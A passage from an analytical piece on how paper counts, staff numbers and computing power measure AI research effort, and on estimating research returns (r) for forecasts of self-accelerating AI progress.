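A paper count includes all of these if researchers publish them, so it can be a reasonable measure of how much AI researchers are adding to knowledge in general. But it gives a failed experiment and a major new training method the same weight, and as Abramo and D'Angelo point out, publications don't contain all the knowledge that research produces. The reply also does little to justify using paper counts in models of whether AI progress will accelerate itself. A new safety method or theorem may be very valuable, but it contributes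 to any such acceleration only if it eventually makes the software more efficient or more capable.

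## The view that paper counts measure neither

A paper count can measure effort or ideas only if its papers come from the research that improved the technology. For language models, much of that research appears in papers on other subjects or in no paper. The research also depends on computing power, which databases of papers don't record. Ho and Whitfill used the number of papers to estimate r, but they call it a "weak proxy".

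### Ideas from other fields

Language models use many ideas from other branches of AI. Ho and Whitfill give the example of the residual connection, which adds the input of a neural network layer to its output and makes networks with many layers easier to train. Researchers developed it for image recognition, and it later became part of the Transformer, the design behind most language models. A count of papers on natural language processing leaves out the vision research that produced the residual connection.

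Economists call it a spillover when research in one field benefits another. The effect of spillovers on r, the number of doublings in efficiency per doubling of research input, depends on how fast the uncounted field is growing. Suppose language models draw equally on language and vision research, and each field publishes 1,000 papers in the first year. Five years later there are 8,000 language papers and 2,000 vision papers a year, and language models are eight times as efficient. An analyst who counts only language papers finds three doublings of input and three of efficiency, so r is 1. An analyst who counts both fields finds a fivefold rise in input, or 2.3 doublings, so r is 1.3.

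Counting all AI papers would include the vision research, but also many papers that never affect language models, such as studies of how to steer a drone or find tumours in a scan. Ideally the analyst would weight each field by how much it contributes to language models, but nobody knows those weights, and they may well change from year to year.

The same problem arises outside language models. Erdil and colleagues point out that research effort on computer chess could mean the few people who work on the best chess programs or everyone who studies game-playing software. They add that past progress often doesn't help choose between such measures, because in many cases none of them passes the λ = 0 test described earlier.

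Analysts who treat papers as output have the same problem. To measure how quickly ideas for better language models appear, they would have to know which of the vision papers contain such ideas.

### Company research that never becomes a paper

Many of the people who train models at AI companies never appear in a paper count. The gap between hiring and publishing was already growing before ChatGPT. In August 2020, Page and Heston compared the two at Apple, Amazon, Facebook, Google and Microsoft in *The U.S. AI Industry's Demand for AI-Skilled Researchers Is Increasing*. They wrote the post for Foretell, a forecasting project of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and it is now on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's website.

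Between 2013 and 2019, the number of AI papers that the five companies published each year stayed roughly constant, while their job postings for researchers with machine learning skills rose more than sevenfold. Page and Heston offer several possible explanations: less of the companies' work may have been suitable for publication, each paper may have taken more effort, or the companies may have chosen to publish a smaller share of their results. They did not try to find out which was right.

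Job postings are an imperfect measure of research effort because they measure how many people a company wants to hire rather than how many work there. Page and Heston checked postings against LinkedIn profiles for 20 companies and found that those with more postings also had more researchers. But they had staff numbers only for June 2019 and June 2020. The five companies' research staff with machine learning skills grew by 27% between those dates, which confirms growth in the final year but not the sevenfold rise.

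Even if the true growth in staff was much smaller, the five companies' papers would be useless for estimating r. An analyst who treated them as effort would find almost no growth in the input, so the growth-ratio estimate would divide by a number close to zero. An analyst who treated them as output and job postings as effort would conclude that research productivity had fallen by about 86%, even though researchers at Google introduced the Transformer in 2017, in the middle of this period.

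Companies still have strong reasons to keep their methods secret. In 2026 Anthropic invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to assess how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Secret research can improve a company's models for years without adding to the number of papers in OpenAlex.

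### Experiments that need computing power

AI researchers have to test their ideas, which can take a great deal of computing power. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) describes researchers and computing power as dependent on each other, because researchers need computing power to find out which ideas work, and there is nothing worth running without them. A paper count gives the same weight to a mathematical proof and to an experiment that used thousands of chips for a month.

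Some ideas also need far more testing than others. According to research from the University of Chicago's XLab, reported in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), the algorithmic improvements that most increase the capabilities of large models are roughly the ones that take the most computing power to find and confirm. If so, two fields with equal numbers of papers could progress at very different speeds because one had more chips.

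When computing power grows faster than the number of papers, leaving out computing power makes research input appear to grow more slowly than it does. The estimate of r is then too high.

### A measure built from computing power and staff

Ho and Whitfill replace the number of papers with an effective research input, F, which depends on labour (L) and the computing power available for experiments (K). They use data on OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. The growth rates are continuous, so a quantity growing at a rate of 1.1 a year roughly triples each year (e^1.1 ≈ 3).

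- gK, the growth rate of computing power, is about 1.3, which means that it multiplies by 3.7 each year. Ho and Whitfill took this from OpenAI's annual spending on computing power.
- gL, the growth rate of labour, is about 0.85, a factor of 2.3 each year. It comes from OpenAI's staff numbers.
- gA, the growth rate of software efficiency, is about 1.1. It comes from estimates of training efficiency for language models.
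- εK, the compute elasticity, is about 0.67. It is the ε in the condition for acceleration given earlier.
- εL, the labour elasticity, is the corresponding figure for staff. If doubling both staff and computing power exactly doubles the research input, the two elasticities add up to 1, so εL is 0.33.

With steady growth, r is still the growth rate of output divided by the growth rate of input. The growth rate of input is now a weighted average:

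r = gA / (εK gK + εL gL)

The sum then goes as follows.

1. Computing power contributes 0.67 × 1.3 = 0.87 to the growth of research input.
2. Staff contribute 0.33 × 0.85 = 0.28.
3. Research input therefore grows at 0.87 + 0.28 = 1.15 a year.
4. r = 1.1 / 1.15, or about 0.96.

On these figures, each doubling of research input yields slightly less than one doubling of efficiency. If Ho and Whitfill had counted only staff, r would have been 1.1 / 0.85, or about 1.3. Including computing power therefore lowers r from above 1 to below it.

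### Why a fixed supply of chips cuts the estimate by three

The value 0.96 describes a company that is buying more chips and hiring more people at the same time. If AI systems take over the research while the supply of chips stays fixed, only the labour half of the input grows with software efficiency.

If software efficiency rises by 1%, the same chips can run 1% more AI researchers. Since the labour elasticity is 0.33, the effective research input rises by only 0.33%. With r = 0.96, this eventually raises efficiency by a further 0.32%. Each round of improvement is about a third as large as the one before, so the gains shrink towards zero. For progress to accelerate, each 1% gain would have to lead to a further gain of more than 1%.

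For this reason, Ho and Whitfill multiply every estimate of r, including those based on papers, by 1 − εK, or about one third. All the adjusted estimates fall below 1. An unadjusted r would have to exceed about 3 to stay above that threshold after the adjustment.

The adjustment assumes that better software doesn't let researchers run more experiments on the same chips. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that past algorithmic improvements have made experiments and training runs more efficient. If doubling software efficiency also halved the computing power needed for every useful experiment, the effective supply of both inputs would double, and there would be no reason to cut r. The XLab result that Josephson describes counts against this, since the most valuable improvements may still need very large experiments.

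The adjustment also assumes that enough extra labour can always make up for a shortage of chips. Under another common formula, extra labour can do so only up to a point. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* gives an example in which an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would speed up software progress by a factor of only about 30. Cutting r by three could therefore be too much or too little, depending on how far software reduces the compute needed for experiments and how much researchers depend on those experiments.

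### Problems with the OpenAI figures

The alternative measure has its own problem with spillovers, because it leaves out the academic work that OpenAI's researchers often draw on. Ho and Whitfill could not include that work because they did not know how much computing power academic researchers had used over the years. They think a broader measure would probably grow more slowly, since both staff and computing power have grown faster at AI companies than at universities. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* similarly finds that OpenAI and Anthropic have expanded their computing power faster than the world as a whole.

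Even a very small amount of academic research would change the result. If the true research input grew at less than 1.1 a year, instead of 1.15, r would be above 1. Ho and Whitfill mention the counterargument that ideas from outside the large companies may be much less useful, because they may not work on the largest models.

The output figure is even less certain. Forethought cites an Epoch estimate that the training efficiency of language models doubled every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 14 months. If the research input grows at 1.15 a year, r is about 1.4 for a doubling time of 5 months and about 0.5 for 14 months. Forethought prefers a doubling time of about 6 months, partly because the Epoch estimate leaves out improvements that developers make after the main training run. That would put r at 1.2.

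The calculation also assumes that efficiency has grown at a constant rate. Ho and Whitfill consider the evidence for this weak, and suggest that progress may have sped up when reasoning models arrived, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that from April 2024 the best score on its capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, rose 90% faster than before. This is only indirect evidence about software efficiency, because developers also used more computing power to train and run their models.

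If software progress was speeding up, however, the true r is higher than output growth divided by input growth. Under the Jones law, the growth rate of A rises only when λ times the growth rate of input exceeds β times the growth rate of A. This means that λ/β, which is r, must be greater than that ratio.

Ho and Whitfill inferred the compute elasticity from OpenAI's budget rather than measuring it in experiments. They used a standard result from economics, that in a competitive market an input's elasticity equals its share of spending. The reasoning is that a company that got more research from its last dollar of computing power than from its last dollar of salaries would move money from salaries to computing power until the two were equal. OpenAI's 2024 budget contained $1 billion for research computing and $700 million for salaries, so computing power's share was 59%. The share rose to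 about 75% when Ho and Whitfill counted only research staff, included pay in company stock and used a broader definition of research. They took the average of the two estimates.

The inference fails if a company can't buy as many chips as it wants, or if it buys them now for research it expects to do later. Ho and Whitfill also say that the elasticity may change over time. Other analysts have chosen very different values for it, as the table shows. The table's last two columns apply each value to Ho and Whitfill's growth rates.

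| Source of the elasticity | Compute elasticity | Labour elasticity | r | r with chips fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill, higher estimate | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.93 | 0.23 |
| Ho and Whitfill, central estimate | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| Ho and Whitfill, lower estimate | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.99 | 0.40 |
| Model by Ryan Greenblatt that Tadepalli uses | 0.45 | 0.55 | 1.05 | 0.57 |
| *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* | 0.30 | 0.70 | 1.12 | 0.78 |

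The value in the bottom row comes from *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which used National Science Foundation data on the share of research spending that goes to labour. That share covers research in general, much of which needs cheaper equipment than AI research does. The choice of elasticity affects whether r is above or below 1, but not whether progress accelerates with a fixed number of chips, which would require a compute elasticity below about 0.16.

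*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* used figures for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, rather than budget shares, to estimate how easily labour replaces computing power. Its two models gave the opposite answers described earlier, so they can't show which row of the table is closest to the truth.

### When AI systems do the research

Staff numbers measure research labour only while people do most of the work, which is becoming less true at AI companies. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed tracking the share of the company's research and development done by AI. It estimated that Anthropic's model Claude led 26% of this work in August 2026.

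*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes how Anthropic reached the 26% figure. The company drew about 15,000 research and development tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into a hierarchy of categories. Claude then examined how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated how much of the work AI did. "Led" means that AI completes most of a task from general instructions while a person supervises. The share of work Claude led had been below 1% in February. In August Claude did none of the measured work entirely by itself, but it at least collaborated on more than 90% of it.

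These ratings come from the company's own model, and the share of work that AI leads is not the same as the amount of labour it adds. Some may be tasks that nobody would have bothered with before. Still, a company whose staff doubled while AI took on a quarter of their work has more than doubled its research labour, so a headcount would understate the growth in input and make r look too high.

Adjusting for this requires knowing how much more research a person achieves with AI assistance. In a July 2026 note on Anthropic's researchers, METR (2026) warns that counting lines of code is not enough, partly because researchers may write code that adds nothing to the research. The note's author guesses that researchers would have to become about 3.5 times as productive to double the overall speed of research, because research also needs computing power. That guess is consistent with a labour elasticity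 of about 0.55, since 3.5^0.55 is about 2. With Ho and Whitfill's elasticity of 0.33, researchers would have to become about eight times as productive.

Even people with access to company records disagree about how much AI contributes. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, summarises METR's later assessment that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The speed-up could be from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed. Tadepalli replied that a company with more productive researchers has a reason to buy more computing power for them. Counting this extra computing power separately, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below half.

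Automation also makes labour harder to distinguish from equipment. A company can use the same chips to run experiments or to run AI researchers, and its budget lists both as spending on computing power. The budget shares that Ho and Whitfill used would then no longer separate the two inputs. Tadepalli's own model of automated research allows chips to replace human workers, but Tadepalli leaves how a company should divide its chips between these uses to later work.

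### The reply from people who use paper counts

Supporters of paper counts can accept that the counts leave out a lot, but reply that a constant error doesn't affect r, as explained earlier. The OpenAI measure also relies on constant ratios. Its staff figures are accurate only if researchers remained a constant share of employees, and its spending figures are accurate only if a dollar bought the same amount of computing power each year or someone corrected for the change.

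This reply works best for a field such as SAT solvers, if most of the researchers publish and don't need many chips. It is much weaker for language models. On Ho and Whitfill's figures, OpenAI's computing power per employee grew by about 57% a year, so the computing power behind each researcher's work was far from constant.

The hiring data suggest that the share of research that reaches publication has changed too. Suppose a field has 800 university researchers and 200 company researchers, and each publishes one paper a year. Six years later, there are 1,600 university researchers, who still publish one paper each, and 1,400 company researchers, who still publish 200 papers in total. The number of researchers has tripled, but the number of papers has risen by only 80%. If efficiency also tripled, the growth-ratio estimate of r is 1 using researcher counts and about 1.9 using paper counts.

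## How the choice changes estimates of diminishing returns

In the computer vision case in the 2024 survey by Erdil and colleagues, efficiency doubled every 9 months between 2012 and 2022, so its continuous growth rate, gA, was ln 2 / 0.75, or about 0.924 a year. The survey's growth-ratio estimate of r, which is gA divided by the growth rate of the number of unique authors, is 1.45. The number of authors must therefore have grown at a continuous rate of about 0.924 / 1.45 = 0.637 a year. At these rates, efficiency multiplied by about 2.5 each year and the number of authors by about 1.9.

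The 0.637 figure was derived by working backwards from the published ratio. The scenarios below are hypothetical; some change how well the count tracks research effort, and others treat papers as the output. The survey counted authors, but a count of papers used as the input would behave the same way.

### Errors that cancel out

A count that misses the same share of the field every year still grows at 0.637 a year, so r is still 1.45.

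A delay between research and publication does not distort the estimate either, as long as the delay is constant and growth is steady. If papers appear a year after the work, the count for 2020 reflects the effort of 2019, which was 47% lower than that of 2020. Every other year's count is too low by the same 47%, as it would be if the database always missed 47% of the field.

A delay that changes length does affect r. If the usual delay had shrunk steadily from 18 months in 2012 to 6 months in 2022, ten years of publications would have covered eleven years of growth in effort. The count would then have grown 10% faster than effort, so the true growth rate of effort would be about 0.58 a year and the true r about 1.6.

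### What drift does to r

The shrinking delay is one example of drift, a change over time in how many papers or authors the count records for each unit of effort. If gC is the growth rate of the count and d is the drift, true effort grows at gC − d, and

true r = gA / (gC − d)

Three values of d show how much this can matter.

- If the count outgrows true effort by 0.05 a year, effort grows at 0.587 and r is 1.57. Over ten years, the count per unit of effort rises by 65%.
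- If the count outgrows true effort by 0.20 a year, effort grows at 0.437 and r is 2.11. The count per unit of effort rises more than sevenfold over the decade.
- If true effort outgrows the count by 0.29 a year, effort grows at about 0.927 and r falls to 1. Each author counted in 2022 then has to stand for about 18 times as much research as an author counted in 2012.

An inflated count therefore makes the estimate of r too low. If papers have become easier to produce, the returns to research are better than the estimate suggests. The figure for computer vision could fall to the threshold of 1 only if papers have become harder to produce.

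Effort per author could rise 18-fold if effort includes computing power, but not if it means only hours of work. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the computing power used to train AI models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Suppose the computing power for computer vision experiments grew fourfold a year, a rate of 1.39, and we use Ho and Whitfill's central elasticities of 0.67 for computing power and 0.33 for labour. Research input would then have grown at 0.67 × 1.39 + 0.33 × 0.637 = 1.14 a year, and r would be about 0.8. Growth in computing power of about 2.9-fold a year would be enough to bring r down to 1.

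The elasticities in that calculation come from a language model company and the growth rate comes from training runs, so 0.8 is not a serious estimate for computer vision. But the calculation shows that leaving out computing power could affect the estimate more than a moderate change in publishing habits. Chan and colleagues also expect existing estimates of r to be too high for a world in which computing power stops growing, because some software improvements only help, or only become possible, with more computing power.

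A paper count can also misstate the growth of effort when papers don't rise in proportion to it. If the coefficient of 0.8 that Adams and Griliches found for scientists and engineers at individual universities held for a whole field, a paper count growing at 0.637 a year would imply effort growing at 0.637 / 0.8 = 0.80 a year, and r would be 1.16. With their coefficient of 0.5 for research spending, r would be 0.73. But their results for the university system as a whole were much closer to proportional, and if those apply, little or no correction is needed.

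Growth in research spending can diverge from growth in effort in the same way. Cunningham and colleagues note that growth in research input can be measured as spending growth minus price growth. But they know of no ready-made price index that suits AI research, because computing power gets cheaper quickly while wages do not. An index that understates price growth by 0.05 a year causes the same error as a paper count that grows 0.05 a year faster than effort.

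### Why the same drift matters more in some fields

The importance of the drift depends on its size relative to the growth rate of the count. A drift of 0.05 is about 8% of the growth rate for computer vision authors, but 60% of the rate for authors who write about SAT solvers, which is only about 0.083 a year. Correcting for the drift would raise r for SAT solvers from 4.2 to more than 10.

The conclusion may still hold in a slow-growing field if r is far from 1 and the data cover many years. For the US economy, Erdil and colleagues divide productivity growth of 1.41% a year by research growth of 5.15% a year and get an r of 0.27. The true r would be 1 only if measured research had grown 3.7 percentage points a year faster than true research from 1948 to 2014, overstating the growth in research over the whole period by a factor of about 12.

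Drift also affects how fast a feedback loop would run. Chan and colleagues estimate how much progress would speed up if AI systems took over all AI research and nothing else held them back. They average Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for three fields, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these values, each doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate by 31%. If software efficiency initially doubles every 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

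The same calculation works for the computer vision example. Under full automation the growth rate g is proportional to A^(λ−β), so dg/dt = (λ − β)g². The time for g to rise tenfold is therefore 0.9 / ((λ − β)gA). Setting λ to 1 makes β equal to 1/r and gives the following results.

- With no drift, r is 1.45 and progress becomes ten times as fast after 3.1 years.
- If the count outgrew effort by 0.05 a year, it takes 2.7 years.
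- If the count outgrew effort by 0.20 a year, it takes 1.8 years.
- If effort outgrew the count by 0.29 a year, r is 1 and progress never speeds up.

These times depend on the choice of λ and on the assumption that computing power is no obstacle. A drift of 0.05 changes the forecast by a few months, less than other uncertainties do. A drift of 0.20 in one direction or 0.29 in the other changes the forecast substantially.

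### Papers as the output

An analyst who believes that papers stand for ideas would put papers in the numerator and keep authors in the denominator. If h is the growth rate of papers per head (the fractional count) and gI is that of authors, papers grow at gI + h, and

r = (gI + h) / gI = 1 + h / gI

The Jones law is about the total stock of ideas, whereas a yearly paper count measures additions to it. Under steady growth the difference doesn't matter, because the total number of papers ever published grows at the same rate as the number published each year.

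If papers per head stay constant, h is zero and r is 1. If papers per head grow by 0.05 a year, r is 1 + 0.05/0.637 = 1.08, and if they shrink by 0.05 a year, r is 0.92. For r to reach the original 1.45, papers per head would have to grow by 0.29 a year. At that rate, a field that began with one paper for every three authors would end the decade with almost six papers per author.

Software efficiency doesn't appear in the formula, so r would be the same whether computer vision systems had not improved at all between 2012 and 2022 or had doubled in efficiency every month.

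The value of 1 results from measuring output as a cumulative total of papers. If each author writes the same number of papers every year, the total can keep growing by the same percentage only if the number of authors also grows by that percentage. In the Jones law, this means λ = 1 and β = 1. A β of 1 would normally mean that progress is getting harder, but in this example papers are no harder to write than before.

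The result also depends on assuming that every paper adds the same amount to the stock of knowledge. Suppose instead that every paper raises the level of knowledge by the same percentage, which is the convention Bloom and colleagues follow for ideas. If the number of papers per author is constant, the growth rate of knowledge is then proportional to the number of authors, whatever the level of knowledge. That means λ = 1 and β = 0, so r is infinite. The same publication records can therefore give an r of 1 or an infinite r, depending on which assumption the analyst makes.

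Even if the analyst settles that question, papers per head are a poor measure of how hard it is to find ideas. If ideas became twice as hard to find and authors responded by putting half as many into each paper, papers per head would stay the same and r would still be 1. Papers per head would fall, and r would drop below 1, if reviewers started asking for twice as many experiments, even if ideas were as easy to find as ever.

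Comparisons between fields are also unreliable because the same growth in papers per head gives a higher r where the number of authors grows more slowly, even if research there is no more fruitful. In linear programming the number of authors grew at only about 0.073 a year, so growth of 0.05 in papers per head would give an r of about 1.7, compared with 1.08 in computer vision.

The analyst must also use the fractional count. With the full count, growing teams would raise r even if the field produced nothing extra.

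If papers are both the input and the output, r is always 1, because the analyst is dividing a growth rate by itself. Two closely related counts can have much the same effect. For example, an analyst might count all computer vision papers as effort and those that report a new best score as ideas. If the second count is always a tenth of the first, both grow at the same rate, and r is 1 in every field and period. Patents carry a similar risk because researchers have used them to measure both input and output, as Erdil and colleagues note.

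The table sets out the main cases.

| Output | Input | Assumption | Output growth | Input growth | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Authors | Count tracks effort | 0.924 | 0.637 | 1.45 |
| Efficiency | True effort | Count outgrows effort by 0.05 | 0.924 | 0.587 | 1.57 |
| Efficiency | True effort | Count outgrows effort by 0.20 | 0.924 | 0.437 | 2.11 |
| Efficiency | True effort | Effort outgrows count by 0.29 | 0.924 | 0.927 | 1.00 |
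| Papers | Authors | Papers per head constant | 0.637 | 0.637 | 1.00 |
| Papers | Authors | Papers per head grow by 0.05 | 0.687 | 0.637 | 1.08 |
| Papers | Authors | Papers per head shrink by 0.05 | 0.587 | 0.637 | 0.92 |
| Papers | Papers | Any | Same as input | Same as output | 1.00 |

When efficiency is the output, r is the quantity forecasters want, although drift makes the estimate wrong by an amount that researchers could in principle measure. If papers are the output instead, r only indirectly measures whether papers per head are rising or falling.

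### How productivity can fall while r is above 1

Besiroglu found that research productivity in machine learning fell, which is compatible with an r above 1. If efficiency grows at a steady rate, productivity falls exactly as fast as the input grows. In the computer vision example, the input grows at 0.637 a year, so productivity falls by 47% a year.

Research productivity halves about 9.2 times over the ten years from 2012 to 2022, so an author in 2022 contributes less than a five-hundredth as much to the growth rate as an author in 2012. Efficiency doubles 13.3 times in the same period, to about 10,000 times its starting level. Dividing 13.3 by 9.2 gives an r of 1.45.

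Bloom and colleagues use this relationship to estimate β. Erdil and colleagues explain that, with λ = 1, the method divides the fall in research productivity by the rise in the technology, both in logarithms. For computer vision, that gives β = 9.2 / 13.3 = 0.69. Percentage gains are therefore getting harder to find, but β is still below λ, so r is above 1. Erdil and colleagues advise against the method because it relies on an approximation that may not hold and is often avoidable, though they accept that it gives good results in the cases where Bloom and colleagues used it.

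The speed at which research productivity falls is a poor guide to r, as computer chips and the US economy show. Bloom and colleagues found that the research effort behind Moore's law rose 18-fold, or just under 7% a year. The number of transistors on a chip grew at about 0.35 a year, so the growth-ratio estimate of r is about 5. Research input in the US economy grew almost as fast as in chips, so with steady growth, research productivity would have fallen at a similar rate of several per cent a year. But r for the US economy is only 0.27, which makes the estimate for chips almost 20 times as high.

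If the paper count or author count grows faster than research effort, research productivity appears to fall faster than it really does. If the computer vision count outgrew effort by 0.05 a year, productivity fell by 44% a year, not the measured 47%. If it outgrew effort by 0.20, productivity fell by 35%. In a field where effort didn't grow, a count that rose by 0.05 a year would make productivity seem to fall by 5% a year, even though each researcher contributed as much as before.

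Drift of about 0.04 a year would be enough to produce a decline of 4% a year, the lower end of Besiroglu's range, while the upper end, 26%, would require drift of 0.30 a year. A small decline in measured productivity is therefore weak evidence that research has become harder unless the analyst has checked the count for drift.

Productivity measured this way falls even when papers are the output and every author publishes the same number as before. The total stock of papers grows at a steady log rate of 0.637 a year, while the number of authors needed to sustain that growth rises by 89% a year. The growth rate divided by the number of authors therefore falls by 47% a year, although papers per author stay flat. A claim that "research productivity" has collapsed in a field is ambiguous unless the speaker specifies whether it means growth per author or papers per author.

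### How far to trust the growth-ratio estimate

All of these results assume that efficiency grows at a steady rate. Cunningham and colleagues give the more general relationship, which in the symbols of the Jones law is

rate of change of ln gA = λgI − βgA

When the growth rate of efficiency is constant, the left side is zero and r equals gA/gI. Otherwise, the ratio differs from r by an amount that depends on λ. Suppose gA is 0.924 and rising by 10% a year, and the ratio is 1.45. The true r is then 1.72 if λ is 1 and 2.11 if λ is 0.5. If gA is instead falling by 10% a year, r is 1.25 with λ = 1 and 1.10 with λ = 0.5. A change in the pace of progress that would be hard to spot in sparse data can therefore distort the estimate of r as much as a fairly large drift in the count.

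Erdil and colleagues show that the ratio becomes more reliable as λ increases, provided the input keeps growing. But λ is usually unknown, and the ratio can be badly wrong. For computer chess, it was almost three times their more careful estimate.

The growth rate of efficiency is also uncertain. If computer vision efficiency doubled every 12 months instead of every 9, r would fall from 1.45 to 1.09. That is three times the change that a drift of 0.05 would cause.

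The uncertainty is even larger for the most advanced AI systems. Tadepalli divides efficiency growth of 0.92 a year by growth of 0.86 a year in the staff of leading AI companies and gets an r of 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. In a simulation of whether AI progress would accelerate itself, Tadepalli finds that learning the true growth rate of efficiency would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with only 11% for research input. But Tadepalli measures input by headcount and considers growth rates from 0.64 to 1.15. An analyst who used paper counts would probably have to allow for a wider range.

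Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and research input both triple each year, so their r is 1. They list estimates of efficiency growth for leading language models that range from 2.5-fold to tenfold a year, partly because some cover only the main training run and others cover the whole development process. If research input triples each year, r ranges from 0.83 to 2.1 across those estimates.

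Later estimates for computer vision have been lower than 1.45. Tadepalli's comparison of published figures includes central estimates of 1.26 from Ho and Whitfill (90% interval 0.73 to 2.09) and 1.2 from another study. Ho and Whitfill describe their input as papers. If papers per head had grown by about 0.09 a year, switching from authors to papers would explain why their estimate is 1.26 rather than the survey's median of 1.44. An updated database or a different period could explain the difference equally well.

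Even accurate growth rates reveal only r, the ratio of λ to β. For the US economy, Bloom and colleagues' central estimate is β = 3.1 with λ set to 1, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses β = 2.4 and λ = 0.75, and Erdil and colleagues' best fit is β = 5.42 and λ = 1.33. The resulting values of r are close, at 0.32, 0.31 and 0.25. Erdil and colleagues calculate that American research input and productivity moved together so closely that 67 years of data are equivalent to only about three independent observations for estimating λ and β separately.

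A more basic weakness is that the growth ratio gives a value of r whether or not the input had any effect. Dividing 0.924 by 0.637 would give 1.45 even if the number of authors had contributed nothing to progress in computer vision, and any other series that grew by 0.637 a year would give the same result. In the American data, Erdil and colleagues could not rule out, at the usual significance level, that research input had no effect on productivity (p = 0.13). For computer vision, they had too little data to test this.

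## Whether a paper stands for a fixed amount of work

A paper count follows research effort only if the work behind the average paper stays the same. Nobody records the hours that go into each paper. Databases do contain the number of papers, the number of people who sign them and the number of names on each one. An identity, meaning an equation that is true by definition, links them:

papers = authors × papers per author (full count) ÷ authors per paper

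Multiplying the number of authors by the average number of papers per author gives the total number of names on all the papers. Dividing that total by the average number of names per paper gives the number of papers.

Suppose that 100 authors sign 1.5 papers each in a year, with three authors to a paper. They produce 100 × 1.5 ÷ 3 = 50 papers. Some years later, 200 authors sign 2.5 papers each, with five authors to a paper, and produce 200 × 2.5 ÷ 5 = 100 papers. Each author signs two thirds more papers without being more productive, because team size also rose by two thirds and papers per head (the fractional count) stayed at 0.5. If everyone works full-time on research, each paper takes two researcher-years in both periods, and the paper count is proportional to effort.

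Team size has grown in practice too, and Harrison found the same for AI papers. Plume and van Weijen (2014) counted articles and authorships in Scopus, where each name on an article is one authorship. Between 2003 and 2013, articles rose from 1.3 million to 2.4 million a year and authorships from 4.6 million to 10 million. The average number of names per article rose 18%, from about 3.5 to 4.2. The average author therefore had to appear on 18% more articles to keep the ratio of articles to authors constant.

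### Publication rates since 1900

Many researchers believe that pressure to publish has made people write more papers than they used to. Fanelli and Larivière (2016), in *Researchers’ Individual Publication Rate Has Not Increased in a Century*, tested this with records from Web of Science. They looked only at authors with three or more initials, because two such people rarely share a name. Their sample contained 41,427 researchers from North America, western Europe, Australia and New Zealand who first published between 1900 and 1998. They counted the papers each researcher published in the first 15 years of their career.

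The number of papers per researcher rose in most disciplines after 1980, but the number of co-authors rose faster. When Fanelli and Larivière divided each researcher's papers by the average number of co-authors, the result fell over the century as a whole and was flat or falling in most disciplines after 1980. A second model, which adjusted for co-authorship differently, put any growth since 1980 at less than 1% a year. That is far below 5% a year, the smallest drift in the earlier calculations for computer vision.

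They also counted the papers on which each researcher was first author, usually the person who did most of the work. People who started in 1998 had one or two fewer first-author papers than people who started around 1950.

Individual fields can still depart from the general trend. Chemists who started in 1980 published about three first-author papers over 15 years, while those who started in 1998 published about five, a rise of almost 3% a year. Rates also rose quickly in Italy, Spain and Portugal, but Fanelli and Larivière think researchers there had mostly moved from national journals to English-language ones that Web of Science covers. That move would raise the database's count of papers per researcher even if nobody was writing more.

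The study has no separate category for computer science, and its youngest researchers began publishing more than a decade before deep learning became widespread. It also leaves out anyone who stopped publishing within 15 years. In machine learning, that would exclude students who write a few papers and then join a company that doesn't publish.

A flat number of papers per head also doesn't prove that the hours spent on each paper stayed the same. Fanelli and Larivière suggest that researchers may now spend more of their time on grant applications and reports, which would leave fewer research hours for each paper, and that each paper may take more effort than before. They did not measure hours, so they could not test either idea.

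### Recent data from arXiv

For more recent years, *Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand, 2026) calculates papers per "active" author, meaning someone who posted at least one paper on arXiv that year. The average has risen smoothly, with no jump after ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

Many newcomers have joined arXiv, so Brand also followed people who had already posted a paper there before 2020. Their paper count rose steeply when every co-author got full credit for a paper, but it was lower and almost flat when Brand split the credit among co-authors. These established authors appeared on more papers mainly because they were working in larger teams. Authors who were new each year showed no clear trend.

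The established authors were also getting older. Senior researchers are often listed as authors on their students' papers, so their full count could have risen even if nobody's habits had changed. People who stop publishing also drop out of the average, which leaves the more productive ones. Both effects inflate the measured growth in papers per author, so they don't weaken the finding that the fractional count hardly grew.

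These figures cover all of arXiv, and machine learning may differ. Papers in arXiv's artificial intelligence category have more than quadrupled in recent years, which Brand calls a major outlier among the large categories. In a category growing that fast, newcomers write a large share of the papers, and the habits of established physicists and mathematicians are a poor guide to how they work.

Brand also used the full text of about 70,000 papers to check whether papers contain more or less than before. The number of figures, tables and formal results such as theorems in each paper did not clearly rise. A growing share of papers link to their code, but the increase did not speed up after 2022. This is some evidence against papers now containing much less, but it is weak evidence about effort, because a theorem can take an afternoon or a year to prove, and several figures can illustrate one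 finding.

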